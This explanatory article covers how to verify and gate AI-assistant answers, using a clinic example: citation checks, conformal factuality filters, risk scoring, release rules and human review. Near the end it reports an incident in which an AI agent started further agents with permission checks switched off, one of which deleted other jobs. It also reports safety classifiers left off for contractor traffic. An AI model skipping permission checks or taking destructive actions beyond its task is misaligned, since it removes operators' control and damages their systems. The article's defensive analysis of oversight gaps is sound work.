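Many assistants attach a citation to each claim, and readers tend to take this as a sign that someone has checked it. But the cited passage may not exist, may be about something else, or may be on the right topic without supporting the claim. A simple lookup catches a citation to section 9 of an eight-section leaflet. If the draft cites the section on painkillers for "one or two ibuprofen tablets will do no harm", the section exists and is relevant, so the checker has to compare the two texts to find that it doesn't support the claim.

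*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a joint marketing contract between two companies. The draft stated that the contract did not address who owned intellectual property, and it cited clause 9. Clause 9 exists but covers revenue sharing, and the system flagged the claim as unsupported.

That flag was correct about the citation, but the claim could still be true. No single clause can prove that a contract leaves something out, so a checker would have to search the whole contract. The same applies to "the leaflet gives no maximum dose". Qian and colleagues acknowledge that claims of absence need their own explicit rules.

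### A critic that does not see the writer's reasoning

GANDR, an assistant for legal questions, consists of a drafter and a critic. The drafter writes a memo in a fixed form and puts a citation after each claim. The critic is the same model in a separate session. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft, but not the drafter's reasoning, which might influence its labels. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong source.

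Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 legal questions. All six used the same open model and the same passages. An answer counted as correct only if a judge model accepted its conclusion and if every citation led to a passage that the search had returned. GANDR got 70.8% right. The next best, a single model given the same memo form and instructions to check itself, got 59.5%, and a model without the memo form got 38.4%.

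The critic doesn't account for this lead. GANDR accepts any draft that passes a simple format check, whatever the critic's verdict, and it accepted the first draft in 912 of 925 runs. In the other 13, it used all three attempts and marked the answer as failed, so rewriting never turned a failed draft into an accepted one. Qian and colleagues attribute the lead to the drafter's setup and the rule for accepting drafts. Part of it may come from leaving out the self-check instructions that the rival system had.

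When the researchers accepted a draft only if the critic had verified 95% of its claims, the system rewrote nearly every draft, the rewrites got worse, and accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The critic may still be useful for flagging claims for human review. Two law-trained annotators, both collaborators on the project, labelled 148 claims without seeing the critic's verdicts. On the 131 claims they agreed on, the critic identified under-supported claims with 80% precision and 88% recall. But its exact label matched theirs only 46% of the time, so its reason for flagging a claim was often wrong.

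The recall figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers sampled equally from the critic's four labels, so the critic had flagged about three quarters of the claims in the sample. The published figures imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims, and that the annotators judged 11 of those 35 under-supported. If the critic flagged 20 of every 100 claims in daily use, then at the same rates 16 of the flagged claims and about 25 of the passed ones would be under-supported, and recall would be only 39%. That estimate rests on just 35 claims, but it is a reason not to treat the critic's approval as proof.

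### Setting the threshold with calibration answers

A claim filter that returns scores needs a threshold, and an operator would like to know in advance how many errors a given threshold will let through. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed *conformal factuality*, which uses answers that people have already checked to set a threshold that limits how often a released answer will contain a false claim.

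The clinic would begin with a set of *calibration answers*, say 99 drafts written for typical questions. Software splits each draft into claims and scores them, and staff mark each claim true or false. For each answer, the software then records one number:

*V* = the highest score of any false claim in the answer

Suppose an answer has a true claim that scored 0.9, a false one that scored 0.7 and a true one that scored 0.4. Its *V* is 0.7. Removing every claim that scores 0.7 or less deletes the error, but also the true claim at 0.4. An answer with no false claims needs no removals, so its *V* counts as lower than any score.

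The software sorts the *V* values from smallest to largest and takes the *k*th as the threshold:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

Here *n* is the number of calibration answers, α is the share of answers the clinic will allow to contain an error, and the brackets mean "round up". With 99 answers and an α of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. The filter then removes every claim that scores at or below that threshold.

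This works because, if a new question comes from the same mix as the 99, its answer's *V* is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, *V* is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance that any false claim remains in the answer is therefore at most 10%.

If the 90th smallest value were 0.62 and the four claims about warfarin scored 0.94, 0.85, 0.58 and 0.31, the filter would keep the first two. The proof holds however poor the scores are, but with random scores the filter would have to delete far more true claims to meet the target.

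### Limits of the guarantee

The 10% is an average over all questions. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are about appointments, and 2% of the answers to them contain an error. The other 20 are about drugs, and 40% of those answers contain an error. The overall error rate is 9.6%, so the guarantee holds, but the clinic would not want to rely on the drug answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the scores for each prompt, so the cut-off can differ between questions.

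The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of calibration answers that the clinic might have drawn. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 questions in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the splits. A clinic that calibrates once on a small set could easily fall well short of its target.

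New questions and answers must also resemble the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on answers from other models, the share of error-free answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the share, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A clinic that changes its model should therefore recalibrate the filter.

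In the guarantee, "true" means accepted as true by the person or program that labelled the calibration answers. If staff check claims against an outdated leaflet when labelling, the filter will reliably pass outdated advice.

### How much text the filter removes

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success, which can make a filter's success rate misleading. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) gives an example. With a 95% target, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to a set of real search questions counted as free of unsupported claims. But the filter had emptied about 90% of the answers, and only 72% of the rest were free of unsupported claims.

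Filtering removed fewer claims in the original experiments. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write short biographies and scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. Fewer than a third of the biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On search questions, it raised the error-free share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

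In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) repeated their tests with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that could search up to three times before answering. The table gives their results for the search questions, converted to rounded numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Target | Empty answers | Answers with every claim supported | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 650 | 350 |
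| 80% | 210 | 620 | 170 |
| 90% | 490 | 430 | 80 |
| 95% | 830 | 150 | 20 |

The 80% target looks like a good tradeoff because it halves the number of flawed answers and loses only about 30 sound ones. Going from 90% to 95% avoids 60 more flawed answers but loses 280 more sound ones. The filter also shortens many of the answers it keeps. On two other sets of questions, it left fewer answers empty, about a quarter or less at the 90% target.

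These results come from only 60 questions per set, and GPT-6 Luna itself judged which claims had support. The scoring method probably made the losses worse. It multiplied how closely a passage matched the search query by how closely the claim matched the passage, and used the score from the best passage. Claims score higher for being on topic, so a false claim about ibuprofen can score as high as a true one, and a threshold high enough to remove the false claim would also remove the true one. An operator with a better scoring method could expect to keep more text at the same target.

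Other researchers have tried to avoid deleting so much. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes doubtful claims less specific instead of removing them, so "take it every six hours" might become "leave several hours between doses". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to make sense together as well as be true, which matters when steps in an argument depend on each other. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers whose claims score well, rather than cutting claims from a finished answer. It reports more useful answers than deletion produces, especially when the claims are interdependent.

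At the clinic, deletion makes sense for general questions where a shorter answer is still useful. If the filter deletes everything in an answer about a patient's own prescription, the question should go to the pharmacist.

### Cheap signals for choosing what to check

Splitting and judging every draft takes time, so an operator may want a cascade in which a quick check selects the drafts that need a full one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, tested how well simple comparisons of words can do this. The simplest signal is the share of the answer's words that don't appear in the retrieved documents, leaving out common words such as "the":

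Missing share = 1 − (answer words also in the documents ÷ all answer words)

The full version adds other signals, such as whether the numbers match and how long a run of words the two texts share, and combines them into one risk score. It takes about 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, compared with 146 and 223 milliseconds for two ready-made checking models.

The researchers scored 2,700 answers, and 35% of them contained something the documents did not support. They then looked at the riskiest 10% and the safest 50%. The table scales the results to a set of 1,000 answers.

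| Risk score | Answers | Unsupported content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Middle 40% | 400 | about 204 | 51% |
| Lowest 50% | 500 | about 70 | 14% |

Three quarters of the answers at the top of the queue were flawed, but an operator who checked only those would find just 75 of the 349 flawed answers. Checking the top half would find at most about 279, so at least 70 or so would be released unchecked. The results also depended on the task. Among answers to questions, 7% of the half ranked safest had unsupported content, compared with 54% for written descriptions of data tables.

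Word matching can make a claim look very safe even when it contradicts its source. Suppose a draft claims that "one or two ibuprofen tablets will do no harm", while the source leaflet warns that "even one or two ibuprofen tablets can do harm". The leaflet contains all the main words of the claim, so the missing share is close to zero.

RAGScope doesn't test a complete cascade, because the researchers never passed the selected answers to a second check and measured the result. The two checking models also ranked these answers by risk less accurately than the low-compute score did, so neither would have made a good second stage. One model received only three sentences from the documents and the other a shortened text, which may have made their rankings worse.

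A trained risk score can fail badly on unfamiliar material. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a simpler trained version on 14,900 examples from six sources, including finance and biomedicine. They measured how often it gave a flawed answer a higher risk than a sound one, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 88% when its training examples came from the same sources as the test, but 47% on sources it had not trained on. The missing share alone, which needs no training, scored 64%. Training on 50 labelled examples from the new source raised the trained score's result to 67%, and 200 raised it to 69%. A clinic could start with the missing share and switch to the trained score once a pharmacist has labelled enough of the clinic's drafts.

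### What the draft leaves out

All of these methods check claims already in the draft, so none of them can detect a missing one. In the original warfarin example, the pharmacist added a line asking the patient to ring the clinic if he had already taken ibuprofen. A claim filter would have passed the draft without that line. Newer models do not necessarily leave out less. On one test of software questions, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because, according to Artificial Analysis, it was more likely to omit key facts.

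An answer can also leave out a source's stake in the question, such as a manufacturer's interest in which painkiller the reader chooses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, define such an omission by four yes-or-no judgments, each worth 1 or 0:

Omission = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*)

*I* is 1 if the source has a relevant interest, *A* is 1 if the answer adopts the source's claim, *M* is 1 if the interest affects how a reader should take the claim, and *D* is 1 if the answer discloses the interest. The result is 1 only if *I*, *A* and *M* are 1 and *D* is 0. If any judgment is unknown, the case stays unresolved, so missing information about a source never counts as evidence that the source is independent.

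This strictness leaves 65 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown judgments unresolved. An operator could immediately settle 50 of those as "no omission", because a single known answer, such as that the draft already discloses the interest, rules out an omission. The program that applies these rules handled all 81 combinations correctly, but people supplied the judgments in invented records. Nobody has yet shown that software can make those judgments from real web pages.

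A simpler option for a small collection is to run the claim check in reverse. Clinic staff mark the warnings in each leaflet that an answer on that topic must include, and the filter looks for each one in the draft. A draft about warfarin and painkillers that never mentions bleeding would go back to the model, even if everything in it is true. The method finds only omissions that staff anticipated, and long lists of required warnings would make every answer read like a package insert.

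## Combining the checks into one release decision

The checks on a single draft can conflict. The safety filter might give the warfarin draft a harm score of 0.5, while the claim filter flags one of its sentences. The release gate has to turn these results into one action.

### The gate's rules

Besides the verdicts of the two filters, the gate needs to know how the request screen classified the question and how many times the model has already rewritten the draft. A clinic could use rules like these, with the gate applying the first one that fits:

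| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The harm score is above 0.8 | Block |
| A check crashed, ran out of time or returned something unreadable | Send to the pharmacist |
| The harm score is between 0.4 and 0.8, or the question is about the patient's own prescription | Send to the pharmacist |
| A claim lacks support, and the model has rewritten the draft fewer than two times | Revise |
| A claim still lacks support after two rewrites | Send to the pharmacist |
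| None of these | Release |

When rules conflict, the one earlier in the list applies. The warfarin draft would normally go back to the model because its sentence about ibuprofen is unsupported, but the rule about prescriptions comes earlier.

When checks cover different faults, as a safety filter and a claim filter do, a draft should have to pass every one of them. Accurate instructions for making a poison would get a perfect score for factual support, and averaging the two filters' scores could let that cancel out a high score for harm. Averaging makes sense when the checks measure the same thing. Anthropic averages the scores from its probe and its external classifier, which both estimate the probability that an exchange is harmful.

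### Limits on rewriting

Each rewrite of a blocked draft gives a fallible check another chance to miss harmful content. Suppose a safety filter misses 10% of harmful drafts, and the model always produces a harmful draft for a certain question. If the gate allows one attempt, the probability that a harmful draft gets through is 10%. With three attempts it is 27%, and with ten it is 65%, assuming the filter's errors are independent across drafts. The probability would rise more slowly if the filter tended to give similar drafts the same result.

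This problem doesn't arise when the check is exact. Software that looks up whether a leaflet has a section 9 gets the right answer every time, so the model can try again without the risk that a false citation passes. The clinic could therefore allow a few retries for a broken format or a citation that doesn't exist, and none for a high harm score. Even harmless retries take time, and they may not help, as in the tests of the legal assistant GANDR.

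### When a check returns no verdict

To see the value of failing closed, suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers a month, 200 of them harmful, and has one safety filter. If the filter times out on 300 random drafts, on average 0.6 of them will be harmful. Failing open would release all 300 unchecked, which may seem acceptable because about 299 harmless answers would arrive on time.

But failures are rarely spread so evenly. If the filter goes down for a whole day, failing open releases about 3,300 unchecked answers, including six or seven harmful ones. Long or unusual drafts may also be both riskier than average and more likely to cause a timeout.

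Failing closed would leave 3,300 questions unanswered during the same outage. The operator can reduce the harm with a fallback that doesn't depend on the broken part, such as the relevant leaflet or a fixed message with the pharmacy's phone number. The gate's software has to treat every result it doesn't recognise as a failure. If it blocks an answer only when the filter returns "unsafe", an empty result from the filter counts as a pass.

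### CareGraph's release rule

Ghawate and Patil wrote out a complete release rule for CareGraph, their experimental health assistant. CareGraph gathers a patient's test results, medicines, symptoms and readings from wearable devices, then writes a summary of what has changed, what information is missing and what to ask a doctor. Ghawate and Patil do not intend it to diagnose or choose treatments.

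Each item of evidence in a patient's record has a label called an evidence key, and the model may cite only the keys on that patient's list. CareGraph releases a draft only if six conditions hold, where ∧ means "and":

Release = schema-valid ∧ patient-match ∧ key-valid ∧ evidence-complete ∧ safety-presentable ∧ artefact-complete

The system releases a draft only if it meets all six conditions. The draft must follow the required format (*schema-valid*) and belong to the right patient (*patient-match*). Every key it cites must be on the patient's list (*key-valid*), and every finding or suggested next step must cite at least one key (*evidence-complete*). Some content fit to show must remain after the safety rules are applied (*safety-presentable*), and the software must have produced all the required files (*artefact-complete*).

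The gate relies on work that starts well before the draft exists. CareGraph goes through eight steps:

| Step | What CareGraph does | What can go wrong, and the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the record, the prompt and the settings | A file is missing, malformed or different from the approved version, so the run stops |
| 2 | Calculates trends in test results and lists missing information | There are too few usable measurements, so it reports "insufficient data" instead of a trend |
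| 3 | Links the patient's data in a graph and picks the ten most relevant items | The graph is required but unavailable, so the run stops |
| 4 | Builds the list of evidence that the model may cite | The list is empty or contains an unknown type of evidence, so the run stops |
| 5 | Has the language model write the draft | The model fails or returns unreadable text, so the run stops or uses a fallback |
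| 6 | Checks the patient's identity, the format and the evidence keys | A key is invalid or a finding has no evidence, so the run stops |
| 7 | Applies the safety rules and removes unsafe items | The rules block the draft or leave nothing safe, so nobody sees it |
| 8 | Produces the readable version and archives the records | A required file is missing, so the run counts as incomplete |

The fallback at the fifth step is a summary that ordinary software assembles without a language model. An operator can switch the fallback off, as Ghawate and Patil did for their main test.

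Ordinary software can check five of the six release conditions exactly, which makes the gate easy to test. It cannot check the sixth, safety, exactly because CareGraph's rules look for phrases that suggest a diagnosis, a change of medicine or false reassurance, and the same idea can be worded in many ways.

None of the conditions establishes that a sentence is true. A draft could cite a real blood test, misstate the result and still pass, and Ghawate and Patil acknowledge that a valid key doesn't prove that the text matches the evidence. A draft could also accurately repeat a wrong trend, because CareGraph's trend calculations were right for 82.7% of 1,700 series of results in a separate test. CareGraph would need a claim filter as well to catch a misstated result, and that filter would have to consult the original test results to catch a wrong trend.

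### What happened in 80 runs

Ghawate and Patil ran CareGraph on 80 synthetic patients, ten for each of eight kinds of health problem. It completed 79 drafts and passed 78 for display.

In the run without a completed draft, the model cited a key ending in "insufficient_longitud_data", apparently a garbled version of a real one. The key wasn't on the patient's list, so CareGraph stopped before the safety stage. Ghawate and Patil suggest allowing a limited number of retries or letting the model choose only from the valid keys. Either would suit this kind of error because the check is an exact lookup.

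CareGraph apparently blocked the other missing answer by mistake. The draft suggested confirming a medicine's dose, frequency and start date, which is sensible record-keeping advice. But a rule meant to catch changes of medicine also matched harmless phrases such as "start date" and "weight change", and CareGraph blocked the draft.

The safety rules were less precise than a release rate of 78 in 80 suggests. They also deleted 56 findings or next steps from the drafts of 44 patients, about one in twelve of all the findings and next steps the model wrote. Ghawate and Patil read the deleted items and judged that most were probably harmless. An operator who counts only blocked drafts would miss these deletions.

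In an earlier test, the same rules had caught 19 of 20 unsafe examples and passed all 19 safe ones. But 19 safe examples are too few to show that false blocks are rare, since rules that wrongly flagged one safe item in ten would still pass all 19 about 14% of the time. The project team had also written the examples itself, and the language model's phrasing differed from theirs.

Ghawate and Patil also compared CareGraph with a simpler system in which the same model, GPT-5.6, wrote a summary from the raw record in a single step. They had changed CareGraph's prompt during the 80 runs, so they included only the 56 patients whose drafts came from the final version.

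| Measure | CareGraph | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to write a draft | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Average length | 661 words | 1,163 words |
| Average tokens read and written | 13,176 | 9,182 |
| Average references to evidence | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Expected trends mentioned | 229 of 244 | 131 of 244 |
| Expected gaps in the record mentioned | 96 of 99 | 67 of 99 |

CareGraph's drafts were shorter and covered more of the expected points, but its model's prompt included the calculated trends and gaps, which the single model had to work out itself. The single model cited more evidence and processed fewer tokens. The researchers compared the drafts before CareGraph's safety stage, so these results cover how the two systems prepare and write a summary but don't test the gate.

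All the patient data were synthetic, and no clinician rated the drafts. The 80 runs show that the gate stopped a draft when a condition failed, but not how many dangerous or misleading drafts it would miss or whether the summaries would help a patient.

The graph also shows a drawback of adding conditions. CareGraph stopped whenever the graph was required but unavailable, yet none of the 56 drafts written with the final prompt cited anything from it. A fault in the graph would have stopped answers that didn't visibly use it. An operator should drop a condition like this unless tests show that it improves the answers.

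### How much a second check adds

The imaginary assistant from earlier, which writes 100,000 answers a month, 200 of them harmful, might now have two checks. A keyword rule catches 70% of the harmful drafts and leaves 60. A guard model then catches 90% of those, so six get through. These figures are invented, and the final six depends on the guard model doing as well on the drafts the rule missed as on any others.

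The keyword rule misses dangerous advice in everyday words, such as "just double it if it still hurts", and the guard model may also find such advice hard to recognise. If this lowers the guard model's catch rate on the 60 drafts the keyword rule misses from 90% to 60%, 24 get through instead of six.

| Result | Keyword rule alone | Both checks, unrelated errors | Both checks, shared blind spot |
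|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 140 | 194 | 176 |
| Harmful answers released | 60 | 6 | 24 |
| Good answers stopped | About 500 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Testing the guard model alone would hardly reveal the problem. If it caught all 140 drafts that the keyword rule catches and 36 of the other 60, it would score 88%, close to the 90% that the operator expected. A more useful test would run the guard model only on harmful drafts that the keyword rule has missed.

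Correlations between real models' errors suggest that six is too low. With the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, checks that miss 30% and 10% of harmful drafts would together let through 13 drafts if their models came from different families, and 16 if they came from the same family. Those averages come from models judging factual statements, so safety filters could share more or fewer errors.

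The bottom row of the table assumes that each check wrongly stops 0.5% of good answers. Each check therefore stops about 500 good answers, and the two together stop about 1,000, minus the few that both stop. The keyword rule stops between three and four good answers for every harmful one it catches. Adding the guard model stops about nine more good answers for each additional harmful one caught if the two checks' errors are unrelated, and about 14 if the checks share the blind spot. If the errors are unrelated, a third check with the same rates as the guard model would catch at most five or six more harmful answers and stop nearly 500 more good ones. The operator would probably do better to improve one of the existing checks.

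The gate could instead block only the drafts that both checks flag. If the checks' errors are unrelated, this would stop only two or three good answers a month, but it would catch only 126 of the 200 harmful ones. Anthropic makes a similar trade-off when it monitors its own staff's use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes a second stage of monitoring that cut false alarms about 185-fold but, in two cases, also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had flagged.

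thezvi considers such losses probably acceptable if they are random, because enough cases remain to reveal a problem. A release gate has less room for error. The monitor can catch a recurring fault at a later attempt, but a harmful answer does its damage the first time a patient reads it.

A compromise is to block a draft when both checks flag it and send it to a person when only one does. In the example with unrelated errors, the gate would block 126 harmful drafts and send about 1,060 others to a person, or about 35 a day. Only 68 of those 1,060 would be harmful.

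### Answers that never reach the gate

These figures hold only if every answer passes through the gate. Suppose 5% reach users some other way, perhaps through a phone app that calls the model directly or a test page that staff forgot to close. Those 5,000 answers would include about ten harmful ones, more than the two checks miss when their errors are unrelated. Better filters would not catch them. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires the operator to close such routes.

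Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026. Like other developers, the company hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations, and many vendors' background checks were inadequate.

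The cause was a single flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed the gap. During the same months, Anthropic was measuring a newer version of its classifiers on ordinary traffic. The encouraging results described earlier came from that traffic and did not apply to the contractors' conversations.

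Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. Constantin reports that it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same platforms, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safety. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. The company also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over several weeks.

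These findings make serious misuse less likely but don't rule it out, because they depend on how much the searching model missed. Anthropic raised the risk it had reported in February from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, the company mainly worries that other gaps like this one may exist, and he agrees.

The same document describes a smaller case with a similar cause, which ai.rud.is recounts. An Anthropic employee, whose use of AI was outside the automated monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Controls Anthropic has since added would very likely have prevented the agents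 from skipping the permission checks.

In both cases, an exemption created for one purpose applied more widely than anyone intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which responds to different incidents, says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A clinic can give only the gate permission to send text to patients, so that an app that skips the gate cannot display an answer. Any unavoidable exemption should have an owner and an expiry date, and should never switch off both blocking and logging. Each day, software can compare the number of answers patients received with the number of decisions the gate recorded. It can also test every route to the assistant with a harmless message that the gate is set to block. If a route returns an answer, the gate is no longer protecting it.

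## Sending some answers to a person for approval

In the warfarin example, the release gate sent the draft to a pharmacist because the question was about the patient's own prescription. An operator can also use other rules to decide which drafts a person reads. The choice of rule affects how many bad answers reach patients and how long patients wait for good ones.

### Ways to involve a person

The simplest design is to have a person approve every answer. A dangerous draft then can't be released just because a filter gave it a low risk score, but a pharmacist, for example, would have to read every answer about Saturday opening hours.

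*Approval by topic* means a person reviews every draft on certain subjects, such as a patient's own prescription, regardless of the filters' scores. *Approval by risk score* means a person reviews any draft that scores above a threshold. The clinic's gate uses both rules.

Under *live supervision*, a clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. The patient usually sees each message when the supervisor does, or earlier, so the supervisor can stop a conversation that is going wrong but can't prevent the patient from seeing the first bad message.

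### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is bad, *L* the loss if the patient receives a bad draft, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad draft, and *c* the cost of the review. The expected losses are:

Release without review = *p* × *L*

Review first = *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Some loss remains after review because the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the bad drafts. Subtracting that remaining loss from *p* × *L* leaves *p* × *d* × *L*, the loss that the review prevents. The rule is therefore:

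Review when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads bank statements and invoices.

Suppose a pharmacist's time costs £90 an hour and a review takes two minutes, so *c* is £3. If a bad draft causes a loss of £500 and the pharmacist catches 90% of bad drafts, review is worth its cost when *p* is above 3 ÷ (0.9 × 500), or about 0.7%. If the pharmacist catches only 30%, the threshold rises to 2%. A draft with a 1% chance of being bad should therefore go to a pharmacist who catches 90% but not to one who catches 30%, whose review would cost £3 and prevent an average loss of £1.50.

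The table gives the threshold for three sizes of loss.

| Loss from a bad draft | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| £2 (a wrong opening time) | Never review | Never review |
| £500 | 0.67% | 2% |
| £50,000 (a serious bleed) | 0.0067% | 0.02% |

For the serious bleed, the threshold is so low that no filter could show that a draft falls below it. The clinic should therefore review every draft about that kind of bleed, which amounts to approval by topic. Risk scores are more useful for the middle row, where only some drafts are worth reviewing. Where the law reserves an act for a licensed person, the clinic needs that person's approval whatever the calculation shows.

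Any threshold for review implicitly puts a price on a bleed, which many people would object to. If a clinic reviews drafts only when their risk is above 1%, and its pharmacist catches 90% of the bad ones, it is acting as if a bad draft costs about £333.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right (*d* = 1), which would put the £500 threshold at 0.6%. If reviewers catch only 30% of bad drafts, a clinic using that threshold would lose money, on average, by reviewing drafts with a risk between 0.6% and 2%.

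Reviewers can also spoil good drafts. If *e* is the chance of that and *M* is the resulting loss, the rule becomes:

Review when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *e* × *M*

With *e* at 1% and *M* at £100, the careful pharmacist's threshold rises from 0.67% to about 0.89%. The cost *c* should also include the harm from delay, since a patient who writes in the evening may not hear back until the pharmacist starts work.

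### The queue

If an assistant writes 100,000 answers a month and the gate sends 2% of them to a pharmacist, reviewing those 2,000 drafts at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, nearly half of one person's working month. If all 2,000 arrived on one day, the clinic would need nine pharmacists working eight-hour shifts to review them that day.

Patients can wait a long time even when the clinic has enough staff on average. Suppose drafts arrive at random and review times vary around an average of two minutes. In the standard queueing model, a draft waits about two minutes on average before review starts if the pharmacist is busy half the time, and 18 minutes if the pharmacist is busy 90% of the time.

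*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* argues that an operator with too few reviewers shouldn't raise the threshold for review to make the queue manageable. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the number of reviews within limits set in advance, the system isn't ready to release anything without a person's approval.

When the staff can't read every draft worth reviewing, the operator should start with those with the highest *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *c*. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking, which multiplied an answer's estimated chance of being wrong by how easily someone could correct it and how serious the error would be, then divided by the cost of review. The test set had 720 answers, half of them wrong, about financial tables and scientific claims, and the budget allowed 144 reviews.

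Ranking by risk alone sent the reviewer about 142 wrong answers, and the fuller ranking sent 144. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the 142, compared with 102 of the 144. A reviewer can easily check a wrong number against a table, but may have to rewrite an answer that extends a finding too far.

A clinic shouldn't copy this ranking exactly. Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves and gave each type a fixed score for how easy it was to correct. In one run, their ranking left every overstretched finding unreviewed. They also gave no credit for withholding an answer that nobody could correct, though withholding a dangerous draft is often the best thing a pharmacist can do.

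Any ranking also depends on a good estimate of *p*. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data that sent 305 of 1,405 test cases to people. Its standard model would have been right on only 39.7% of those cases, compared with about three quarters of the rest, so the system was good at finding hard cases. But those 305 cases contained only about 43% of all the errors, so even perfect reviewers would have missed the other errors.

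Confident mistakes are particularly hard to find. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should check. When staff could review 20% of the answers, methods that used only the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of the confidently wrong ones. Picking answers at random would catch about 20%. Probes on the models' internal computations caught 26% to 40%, but a clinic that rents its model usually can't use them. This is another reason to choose answers for review by topic when an error could do serious harm.

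### Reviewing everything first, then less

An operator can begin by approving every answer, then review fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic began piloting an AI system that renews prescriptions a licensed provider has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from writing new prescriptions or handling controlled drugs, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase.

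Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the system could work alone, and then 10% of later cases. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a stage in which doctors review 1,000 cases afterwards. Reviewing cases afterwards can measure the error rate, but it is too late to protect those patients.

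TechTarget reported that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of early cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) was describing pilots by four companies.

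Even 250 reviews without an error would not show that the system is safe enough to run alone. If reviewers find no errors in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 250 cases, the limit is about 1.2%. Under the routing rule, with a £500 loss and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, review is worth its cost when the error rate is above 0.67%. Bringing the limit below that threshold would take about 450 cases in which reviewers find no errors, and more if they overlook some.

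### Google's test of approval after the conversation

The most detailed test of human approval is Google's study of g-AMIE, a version of its experimental medical chatbot AMIE (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). g-AMIE interviews the patient but gives no diagnosis or treatment advice until a doctor has approved it. The review can happen later, so no doctor has to be available during the interview.

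g-AMIE first asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks questions that could distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises what the patient has told it, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will read the conversation.

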